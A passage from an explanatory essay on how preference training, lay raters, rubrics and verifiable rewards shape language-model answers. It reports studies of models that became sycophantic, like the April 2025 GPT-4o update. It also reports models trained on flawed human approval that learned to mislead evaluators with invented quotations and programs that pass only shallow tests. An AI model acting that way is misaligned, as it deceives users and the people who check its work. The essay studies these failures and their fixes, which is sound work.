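Each prompt included the percentage of the population that chose each option, which made the models' task easier. The researchers tested no base models, but they did test versions without the trained tendency to refuse requests. Removing that tendency widened one model's predictions and narrowed the other two's, so this part of post-training has no uniform effect on variety. The results are a good reason not to blame post-training for every narrow simulation of a survey, but they are less informative about advice, where nobody has asked the model to predict a particular person's answer.

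Fine-tuning on people's own survey answers can also undo narrowing. Skobelev and colleagues needed only about 3,000 answers to bring their four assistants within 10% of the rate at which people's answers match one another. Smaller training sets could make answers narrower. One model started close to the human rate, but early in training its answers to a US survey matched one another more than twice as often as people's did. Before this fine-tuning, two of the four models wrote more varied computer programs than human programmers did. Whether post-training narrows answers therefore depends on the examples and on what the training rewards, and ordinary preference training doesn't reward matching a population.

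### Best judgment or a random draw

All these comparisons treat the human distribution as the standard, but an assistant arguably shouldn't try to match it. People who consult a doctor or a lawyer want the adviser's best judgment, not an opinion picked at random from the public, and the same may be true of people who consult an assistant. Several of the researchers would agree. Taubenfeld and colleagues say they don't argue that an assistant should sample its advice from the population, and Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating a match with public opinion as a goal in itself.

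For the individual user, a random draw is a bad deal even on matters of taste. Suppose an assistant knows nothing about the resident who asks about the main street. If it always answers "yes", it matches the resident's own preference 60% of the time. If it samples in proportion to the population, the chance of a match is

$$0.60^2+0.15^2+0.25^2=0.445,$$

or about 45%. The case for sampling rests on what happens to everyone together. If 1,000 residents ask, a majority model gives all of them the same advice, while a sampling model preserves the city's division. But it does so by telling many people something that doesn't suit them, and it keeps each of them ignorant of the other views.

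The objection holds completely on factual questions with good evidence, such as whether shaving thickens hair. On questions that experts still dispute, such as why the Neanderthals died out, it also holds against sampling. The best judgment there is a range of explanations, so an adviser who thinks one is 50% likely and another 30% likely should say so. Picking one at random would hide those likelihoods, which the user needs to know.

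Personal decisions are harder. Taubenfeld and colleagues mention a user deciding whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam. A good adviser would ask how close the friendship is and how important the exam is, rather than pick an answer at random. The ten people who judged each dilemma may have disagreed partly because they imagined such details differently. The objection therefore rules out a random answer, but it doesn't justify giving everybody the same one. An assistant can ask about the missing details or explain which choice suits which priorities. If it has to choose without them, consistent advice is defensible for one user, but it pushes millions of people the same way. A human adviser with a fixed bias does less damage because other advisers have different biases. The agreement between models suggests that this safeguard is weak among assistants.

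The objection is weakest on moral and political questions such as abortion. We trust a doctor's judgment over the public's because we can check whether doctors are more often right about illness. We can't similarly check whether a model's view of abortion is better than that of the people who disagree with it. Sampling is still a poor alternative, since two users could ask the same question and get opposite advice without learning that the other view exists. Describing the main positions seems best, and OpenAI and Anthropic both already ask for this by default in their written rules.

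Post-training is compatible with answers that present several views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the view that longer chatbot replies usually include a few perspectives anyway, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model to give several defensible views in one reply. Sorensen and colleagues point out two difficulties. First, people tend to prefer assertive answers, which may teach models to pick a side. Second, as with the developers' written rules, somebody has to decide which views to include. Stating how much support each view has would help, but models at the time were poor at this.

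The objection doesn't apply when the user wants the range of answers a population would give. A researcher who tests a questionnaire on simulated respondents needs unpopular answers to appear in realistic numbers, and a model that always gave its best judgment would be useless for this. The same is loosely true of creative work. If a thousand people ask for a story about a doctor, they don't all need to get the same story, even if it is the best one.

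## What lay raters reward when they cannot check an answer

Raters can be mistaken about facts, though not about their own preferences, such as whether they want a main street closed to cars. Most raters are laypeople on most of the subjects they judge, and preference training amplifies their mistakes as readily as their knowledge. Whether it makes answers more accurate depends on whether the raters or the people who wrote the corpus knew more about the subject.

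### Who knows the answer

Sometimes the raters do. In the shaving example, a 60% majority for the dermatologists' answer was enough to nearly eliminate a popular error.

On other questions the corpus contains expertise that the raters lack. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find the car behind one of them. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a switch. Switching wins two times in three, as many web pages explain, but most people who are new to the puzzle think it makes no difference. Suppose the reference model recommends switching 70% of the time, while 60% of raters prefer the answer that switching makes no difference. After training at β = 0.1, the model recommends switching 4% of the time.

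For a third kind of question, such as when an obscure village church got its bell, the corpus doesn't contain the answer and the raters don't know it. The reference model produces various dates, and raters have no reason to prefer one to another. Training leaves the dates about as likely as before but favors whatever else raters like in an answer, such as a confident tone, so the model sounds surer without becoming more accurate.

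Most pools of raters will include some people who know the answer and some who don't. Suppose a share $k$ of raters know the right answer and choose it, while the others go by how the answers sound and pick the wrong one with probability $s$. The right answer then gets a majority only if

$$k > 1-\frac{1}{2s}.$$

If 75% of uninformed raters prefer the wrong answer, more than a third of all raters must be informed for the right answer to win a majority. Near that threshold, a small change in the share of informed raters has a large effect on the model's answers. With two answers that start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the model gives the right one 27% of the time if 30% of raters are informed, and 88% of the time if 40% are.

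### How much raters check

In Anthropic's 2022 project, workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Bai and colleagues say a dead link is probably one of the simplest lies to expose, since it takes only one click.

The reward model trained on these workers' choices picked the better answer 86% of the time on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with an average human score of 75%. But it was confidently wrong on three items. In each, it preferred a thorough, sophisticated-sounding but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, someone asks how US presidential elections work. The answer that the test counts as better apologizes and suggests trying Google. The other describes the Electoral College at length but says that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of their votes. There are 538 electors, and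 a candidate needs 270 votes.

Three mistakes are only an illustration. Anthropic's researchers wrote the misleading election answer, and the reward model may have scored it too highly partly because it was trained only on answers from language models. A rater could also reasonably find "I don't know" unhelpful. Still, someone who doesn't know the number of electors can't tell that the longer answer is worse.

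Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how many errors laypeople miss. They had several language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with instructions to sound assertive, to sound cautious, or neither. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each text without seeing the instruction, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

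| Style of the text | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, which actually contained the most. The cautious texts were more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they expected to find, so they were not neutral judges, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 22 points.

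Combining the crowdworkers' verdicts probably widened the gap. Four people usually judged each text, and the researchers took the majority verdict, counting a tie as half an error. If each person notices an error 30% of the time, the combined verdict records it only about 22% of the time. This follows from Condorcet's theorem, since a majority vote is less reliable than a single voter when each voter is more likely to miss the error than to see it.

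A separate group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, either because the raters didn't notice them or because they didn't much mind them. General impressions also influenced judgments of fact. When Hosking and colleagues showed workers a text that a model had written for a different request, the workers marked it as less factual, even though being irrelevant doesn't make a text false.

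### Tone and length

Quality ratings in the same study rose with perceived assertiveness (correlation 0.68). This doesn't prove that an assertive tone raised the ratings, because better answers may also sound more assertive. Ratings also rose with length until the texts became repetitive.

Raters seem to dislike doubt more than they like certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined datasets of human and synthetic comparisons used to train an open reward model. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%).

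The reward model had a much stronger preference. Its average score was 4.03 for plain openings to an answer, 0.82 for openings that expressed certainty and −1.86 for hedged ones. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The test probably exaggerates the effect, because the reward model scored only opening words such as "I think it's", without the rest of the answer. But the direction matches the models' behavior, since base models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and models trained with human feedback did the reverse.

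A model can sound certain just by leaving out hedges. In an experiment in the same paper, 25 people saw questions about little-known capital cities and the opening words of an AI system's reply, then decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements of certainty, but on hedged statements only about 10% of the time. Raters who merely prefer plain wording may therefore be teaching the model to convey confidence it doesn't have.

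Newer reward models still have some of these biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model on a standard ranking. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" reduced the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

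The preference for length has partly reversed. An older reward model in the test favored long answers, but several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove this preference, penalized them. On school mathematics problems, the newer models more often scored a wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one was wordy. Developers can evidently change which traits a reward model favors, but it is harder to make it reward only accuracy.

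### Wrong answers that became more convincing

If raters miss errors in persuasive answers, training on their approval may teach a model to persuade. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. The other wrote short programs.

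The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. A pilot study showed that people evaluating programs mostly ran a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. After training, 35 people from Upwork had up to three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had up to ten minutes to judge each program.

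| Source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first case, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two options, which is worse than random guessing. If they judged independently, a majority vote among them would have been wrong even more often.

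After training, the model gave more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. When asked how a change in the funding of open-access journals would affect publishers, it argued for the wrong option using made-up quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics" supported it. The programs it wrote were also harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

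Three minutes is very little time for such a long passage, so the results apply mostly to hurried raters, though they had a reason to try, since they earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. The reward for programs also came from the researchers' imitation of shallow checking, not from human feedback. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, accuracy rose and the model's wrong answers misled people far less, which supports the explanation that flawed rewards caused the problem.

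### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreement with a user's stated or implied belief at the cost of accuracy. Unlike the rater errors described so far, which push the model towards one answer for everyone, it makes the answer depend on who is asking. If one user thinks that unused muscle turns into fat and another thinks it doesn't, a sycophantic model tells both that they are right. Because its answers follow the user's belief, they match what most authors wrote or what experts think only by coincidence.

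Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five AI assistants were sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. In existing comparison data, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

Later work suggests that the link to raters is weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three human preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate and raters were right to reward it.

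### From a small bias to a sycophantic model

Even a weak preference can matter after training, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $A$ be 1 for an answer that endorses it and 0 for one that corrects it. In the notation used so far, where a smaller β gives the reward more power (their β is the inverse), the optimum of preference training changes the probability of agreement by

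$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}.$$

The covariance is positive when agreeing answers from the reference model tend to have higher values of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones, and only then does training make the model more sycophantic. If $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average among correcting ones, the result takes a familiar form:

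$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0},$$

where $q_0$ and $q$ are the probabilities of agreement before and after training.

In one of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, someone asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and hesitantly guesses that it does. Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time, and 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another, the two rewards differ by 0.2. At β = 0.1, $m_1/m_0$ is about 7.4, and agreement rises from 20% to 65%. If the reference model agreed only 1% of the time, agreement would rise to 7%, so the raters' preference adds fewer wrong answers when the model already gives the correct one almost every time.

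With a large β, the comparison depends only on the average reward of each kind of answer. With a small β, a few exceptional answers can reverse it. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1 point, while one correcting answer in ten earns 2 and the rest earn nothing. Agreement has the higher average reward, and training at β = 1 raises the share of answers that agree from 20% to 29%. At β = 0.1 that share falls almost to zero, because training puts nearly all the probability on the corrections that earn 2. Strong training, meaning a small β, can therefore favor corrections over agreement if the model can produce an excellent correction and raters recognize it.

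To trace the reward gap back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues take every pair of an agreeing and a correcting answer and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one:

$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(\text{agreeing}\succ\text{correcting})}{1-P(\text{agreeing}\succ\text{correcting})}\right].$$

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, $B$ equals the average reward gap. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is still positive as long as $B$ is larger than an allowance for the error. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still leave $B$ negative if a few are so groveling that nearly every rater rejects them. For example, if agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% overall, but $B$ is slightly negative.

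Raters might prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the same person writes a prompt and judges the answers. Anthropic's workers did both in 2022, while OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to customers' prompts. Nobody seems to have compared the two arrangements directly.

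To measure how often rewards favor agreement, the researchers added a user's doubt or wrong guess to trivia questions and common misconceptions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three open reward models scored them. The answers written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

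That figure may partly reflect style, since the supportive instruction probably also produced warmer answers. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct. One asked for the assistant's favorite color and suggested blue. In a second test, the researchers sampled several ordinary answers from another model and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more answers, the chosen answer became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward had favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This shows that the gap carries over from staged answers to ordinary ones, though one would expect nearly this result from how the test was set up.

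Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

In the muscle example, a penalty of 0.2 cancels the reward gap and returns agreement to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this method changes the result of ordinary preference training less than any other way to stop training from increasing sycophancy. They did not train a model with it, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

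The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a soft endorsement. It also requires someone to know that the user's belief is false, which an uninformed rater doesn't. Otherwise, it would also penalize a model for agreeing with users who are right. Fein and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to remove the preference for agreement from reward models. The models had favored a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right, and the researchers could not lower this rate without side effects such as less agreement with correct suggestions. Replacing raters with AI judges may not help, because prompted judges have chosen flattering answers more often than people did.

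### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

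The GPT‑4o update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The users were rating answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most sycophancy. But OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

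The checks before release had mostly looked good. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but their approval was unlikely to reveal sycophancy. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. OpenAI's release checks didn't test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Afterwards the company promised to add such tests and to let problems like this block a release.

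### What lay raters get right

Raters also reject many popular falsehoods. Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or objected to a right one. On most of these prompts, the reward models scored correcting the user above agreeing. Bai and colleagues found that training on their workers' preferences raised the larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and that the gain grew with model size. GPT-4 also gained most of its advantage on that test after RLHF. A plausible reason is that raters only have to recognize a good answer, which is easier than writing one. A larger model has learned more from its corpus, so it produces good answers more often.

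Developers can also ask raters to reward accuracy. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest, and Bai and colleagues presume that this explains some of the gain in honesty. But such instructions do little if raters have no time to follow them. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the workers still missed most of the errors. They were paid 60 pence to check two texts for a list of faults, which is less than three minutes' work at the study's median pay of just over £13 an hour. More time, better pay or raters with specialist knowledge would presumably help.

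Developers can also reduce sycophancy after a model has learned it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this task to AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents proposed training methods for Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, and tested each in a run of about 30 minutes on a single processor. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers discarded methods that significantly harmed general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. The best methods made the model less likely to give in to a user's false belief. The improvement also appeared on a test the agents had never seen and on a larger model. The methods were evaluated with benchmarks rather than by lay raters, so this approach requires questions whose correct answers are already known.

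## Experts, rubrics and answers that can be checked

Lay raters do the most harm on questions where they cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one. A developer can instead hire specialists to rate answers to these questions or to write down what a good answer contains. For some questions, a program can check the answer without relying on anyone's opinion.

### Specialist raters

Hiring specialists doesn't change the training procedure. When a dermatologist picks the better of two answers about shaving, the reward model is trained on that comparison like any other. When a developer uses raters' judgments as evidence about difficult facts, Coyne would even allow it to exclude everyone without the relevant expertise. The question put to raters should also suit the purpose, and Coyne's example asks whether the answer is true, given what the rater knows.

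A few specialists can replace a large crowd. If three specialists judge independently and each is right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time. Matching that accuracy would take nearly 90 laypeople who are each right 60% of the time.

Mixing the two groups wastes much of this advantage. By Bayes' rule, an independent vote from someone who is right with probability $p$ multiplies the odds in favor of an answer by $p/(1-p)$. This factor is 9 for the specialist and 1.5 for the layperson. Five laypeople who disagree with the specialist multiply the odds against the specialist's answer by 7.6, and six by 11.4, so the specialist should outweigh five laypeople but not six. Training a reward model on equally weighted comparisons lets two laypeople outvote the specialist. To avoid this, the developer has to give specialists' votes more weight or send specialists the questions they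 know about.

It is harder to say how much specialist knowledge helps in practice. Crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found, but the researchers had checked the texts more carefully, so the difference does not show how much knowing the subject helps.

### How a rubric becomes a score

A comparison shows which answer the dermatologist preferred but not why. A rubric records the reasons so someone else can apply them. A person who knows nothing about skin can't say whether shaving thickens hair, but can easily check whether an answer says it doesn't.

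Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each question its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. An AI judge decides whether an answer $y$ meets each criterion, and the reward is

$$r(y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j(y)$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The sum resembles OpenAI's rule-based rewards, except that the criteria belong to one question. Gunjal and colleagues use weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. An invented rubric for the shaving question shows how these add up:

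| Criterion | Weight | "No" without explanation | Detailed "yes" | Detailed "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that shaving does not thicken hair | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains that blunt tips feel coarser | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Suggests seeing a doctor about sudden changes in hair growth | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Avoids recommending treatments nobody asked about | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
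| Total | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Score | | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

Suppose the model writes only the two detailed answers and starts by giving "yes" 70% of the time. With these scores as rewards and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of "no" by about 31, so the model ends up answering "no" 93% of the time. The number of people who believe the myth doesn't affect this result.

The rubric's weights affect which answer scores higher. With the current weights, a correct answer without an explanation ties with a detailed wrong one, so a model that rarely writes detailed corrections would learn little about hair from this rubric. Raising the first weight to 3 would give the short "no" a score of 0.80 and the detailed wrong answer 0.39. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights can be brittle. They got their best results by showing the AI judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall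 rating from 1 to 10. The judge then decides how much each criterion counts, which gives its own preferences more influence on the score.

Gunjal and colleagues found that models did worse when trained with the same criteria for every question, such as whether the answer contains correct information, than with criteria written for each question. They attribute this to the general criteria's lack of specific detail. Judging whether an answer contains correct information also requires the judge to know the correct answer already, a need that a rubric should remove.

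### Physicians' rubrics

The best-known expert rubrics come from HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop the test, which contains 5,000 health conversations. An equal split would give each physician about 19 conversations, so any one rubric may reflect the judgment of very few people.

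Leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year. But their worst-case performance was about a third lower than the average, and they didn't reliably handle emergencies or ask for missing information. A model can therefore score well on average over thousands of rubrics and still give some dangerous answers.

Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench to compare several training methods. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 of the benchmark's prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training made those that scored above average for that prompt more likely.

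| How the model was trained | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| AI judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a language model, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a language model, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with the judge's unaided rating, a reference answer added about 8 points, a rubric without a reference answer added about the same, and the two together added 12. The weakest rubric method beat rating against a reference answer by 0.3 points on 1,000 conversations, a negligible difference, though the paper describes the method as significantly better.

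The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a language model derived from reference answers. A specialist can therefore save time by writing one good answer and leaving the list of criteria to a model. But this makes it harder to tell whose expertise the reward represents, because the reference answers may come from experts or from stronger language models. In the second case, much of the supposed expert judgment comes from another model's corpus and post-training.

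In a separate experiment with about 20,000 medical prompts, models trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than models trained on ratings the AI judge gave without a rubric. GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded the results, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly. Training on science questions gave a smaller relative gain, up to 7%, on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice test. That gain is more convincing because the test has an answer key.

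All of these comparisons are with AI ratings or imitation. Gunjal and colleagues did not train a model on ordinary human preferences, so we can't tell from their results how much better rubrics are than lay raters. They did test whether rubrics help AI judges recognize an answer that a health practitioner had approved. Rubrics helped judges of every size, and helped small ones most. But the other answer in each pair was an altered version of the approved one, and choosing between two independent answers may be harder.

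### Why a checker doesn't count heads

Gunjal and colleagues treat a verifiable reward as the simplest rubric, with one criterion and a weight of 1. The model attempts a problem several times. Each attempt earns 1 if it passes the automatic check and 0 otherwise, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

If $q_0$ is the reference model's probability of a correct answer, the formula for preference training gives

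$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\times e^{1/\beta}.$$

At β = 0.1, the last factor is about 22,000. An answer that the reference model gives once in 1,000 attempts would rise to 96% of attempts. A 60% majority of raters would raise the same answer to only about 5%. The result is the same whether the other 999 attempts repeat one popular error or contain 999 different ones, since each gets zero reward.

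The corpus still matters through $q_0$. If the correct answer starts with a probability of one in a million, the same training raises it to only about 2%. The model also has to produce the answer before training can reward it. An answer with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16 attempts. When every attempt fails, they all earn zero, so the rewards don't distinguish a near miss from nonsense.

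A rubric can give partial credit to a nearly correct answer. Researchers call such a reward dense and a single pass-or-fail result sparse. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) combines dense rewards with guidance from specialists. Rubrics can also improve training where an answer key exists. A program that checks only the final number accepts a solution in which two errors cancel out. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes mathematics rubrics that penalize such errors.

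### An algorithm that experts thought impossible

Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the school method takes about $n^2$ steps. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reduced this to about $n\log n\log\log n$, and in 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached $n\log n$. Specialists widely believed that no algorithm could do better.

In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm, found by one of its models, that needs only about

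$$n(\log n)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

steps. In the first version, ε was $2^{-182}$, far too small to speed up any real calculation. But Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, considers the size of ε irrelevant, because for large enough numbers the gain exceeds all the progress since 1971. He remarks that most of the other results in OpenAI's release were at least supposed to be true, whereas "This one was not."

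The example shows that a model's answer can differ from the majority view in the literature, but not that the model could do without the literature. The new algorithm builds directly on Harvey and van der Hoeven's, so specialists' writing contained both the mistaken belief and much of the method used to disprove it.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, lists another surprise from the same release, a result about building quantum operations that he calls the opposite of what most experts expected. In November, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. These results are exceptions, though, and the model often proved what specialists already believed.

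We don't know which stage of training made the multiplication result possible. Verifiable rewards are an obvious candidate, but the model also needed mathematics from its corpus and time to search for a proof. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. We also don't know what the model would have said if a user had just asked whether $n\log n$ was optimal. Without working on the problem, it might well have repeated the usual view.

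A proof also lets other people settle whether a result is correct without a vote. About 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI later determined how many operations the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, requires in a standard model of computation. Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because a proof checker cannot check that. Harvey would want a Lean expert to check the definitions and the theorem's wording.

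### When experts are wrong or divided

Suppose specialists had written a rubric in September 2026 for the question of how fast computers can multiply. They might reasonably have required answers to say that $n\log n$ is probably the limit. A month later, the correct answer would have lost points under that rubric. The specialists could revise it in minutes, but a model trained on the old version would need new training or an up-to-date source in its prompt. A better rubric would have required answers to give the best known algorithm and say whether anyone had proved it optimal.

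Medicine has few proofs that can correct a rubric in this way, so an error shared by everyone who wrote it can last much longer. The 97% chance that a majority of the three specialists is correct assumes that their errors are independent. If they all learned from the same school and their errors all come from its doctrine, their majority is right only 90% of the time, and adding a hundred more specialists from that school would not help. HealthBench's mix of countries may reduce this risk, but physicians around the world read many of the same journals and guidelines.

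Specialists also disagree with one another. Aaronson was skeptical of his colleagues' confidence about matrix multiplication. Many computer scientists doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in October. The AI safety researchers in *TASTE* often disagreed too.

A rubric can hide disagreement among experts as thoroughly as a majority vote does. If 60% of the experts writing a rubric favor one explanation for the extinction of the Neanderthals and make it an essential criterion, every answer that prefers another explanation loses all the points for that criterion. The experts can instead require an answer to present the main explanations and say that researchers disagree. They then have to agree only on which explanations are serious. The developer's choice of experts still matters, because a panel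 drawn from one camp may leave out the other camp's explanation.

### Whether checkable skills carry over

No program can check the answers to most questions people ask an assistant, such as whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam. Verifiable rewards would influence these answers only if the model learned something from mathematics or code that also helps with such questions.

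This seems plausible for some factual questions. A model that has learned to work through a problem step by step could conclude that the myth about shaving is false, even if most authors repeat it. Step-by-step reasoning wouldn't reveal when an obscure church got its bell if the corpus doesn't contain the date. On abortion, it might expose a contradiction in an argument, but it couldn't determine how much weight each value deserves.

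The evidence for such transfer is limited. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a study in which researchers used verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open ones. The combination worked better than either reward alone. If training on checkable questions had taught the model everything it needed for the open ones, adding rubrics should have made little difference. The result is compatible with partial transfer but doesn't demonstrate it, because each reward may have improved the model only on its own kind of question.

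In Gunjal and colleagues' science experiment, by contrast, training a model on written answers graded with rubrics improved its score on a test with an answer key. But the researchers had chosen training questions to match the test's subjects, so the skill carried over to a new format but perhaps not to other subjects.

Success in mathematics doesn't guarantee good judgment about everything else. Most of the models in *TASTE* did no better than chance, in the same year that an OpenAI model solved famous open problems. Sherburn's models designed research well, but they had the results of earlier experiments to learn from. A skill learned from checkable tasks may therefore be most useful on open questions where the model can test part of its answer, for example by running a calculation or looking up a source.

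## How much of the corpus survives post-training

A common way to sum up post-training is that a few judges have replaced the crowd. Written out, the argument runs:

1. A base model's answer probabilities combine what very many authors wrote.
2. Post-training reweights these answers by the judgments of a few raters, AI judges and rule-writers.
3. So the finished model's answer reports what the few think.

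The first premise is roughly true, although prolific authors count for more than occasional ones. The second is also true, except that AI judges and reward models also reflect preferences from their own training corpora. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because reweighting answers doesn't make people their authors.

### What the formula keeps

Preference training multiplies the reference model's odds of giving one answer over another by a factor that depends on the raters' preferences. If the raters are evenly split, the odds don't change. If they aren't, the outcome depends on how strongly the reference model favors one answer. The table shows what share of raters must prefer the less common answer to make the two equally likely.

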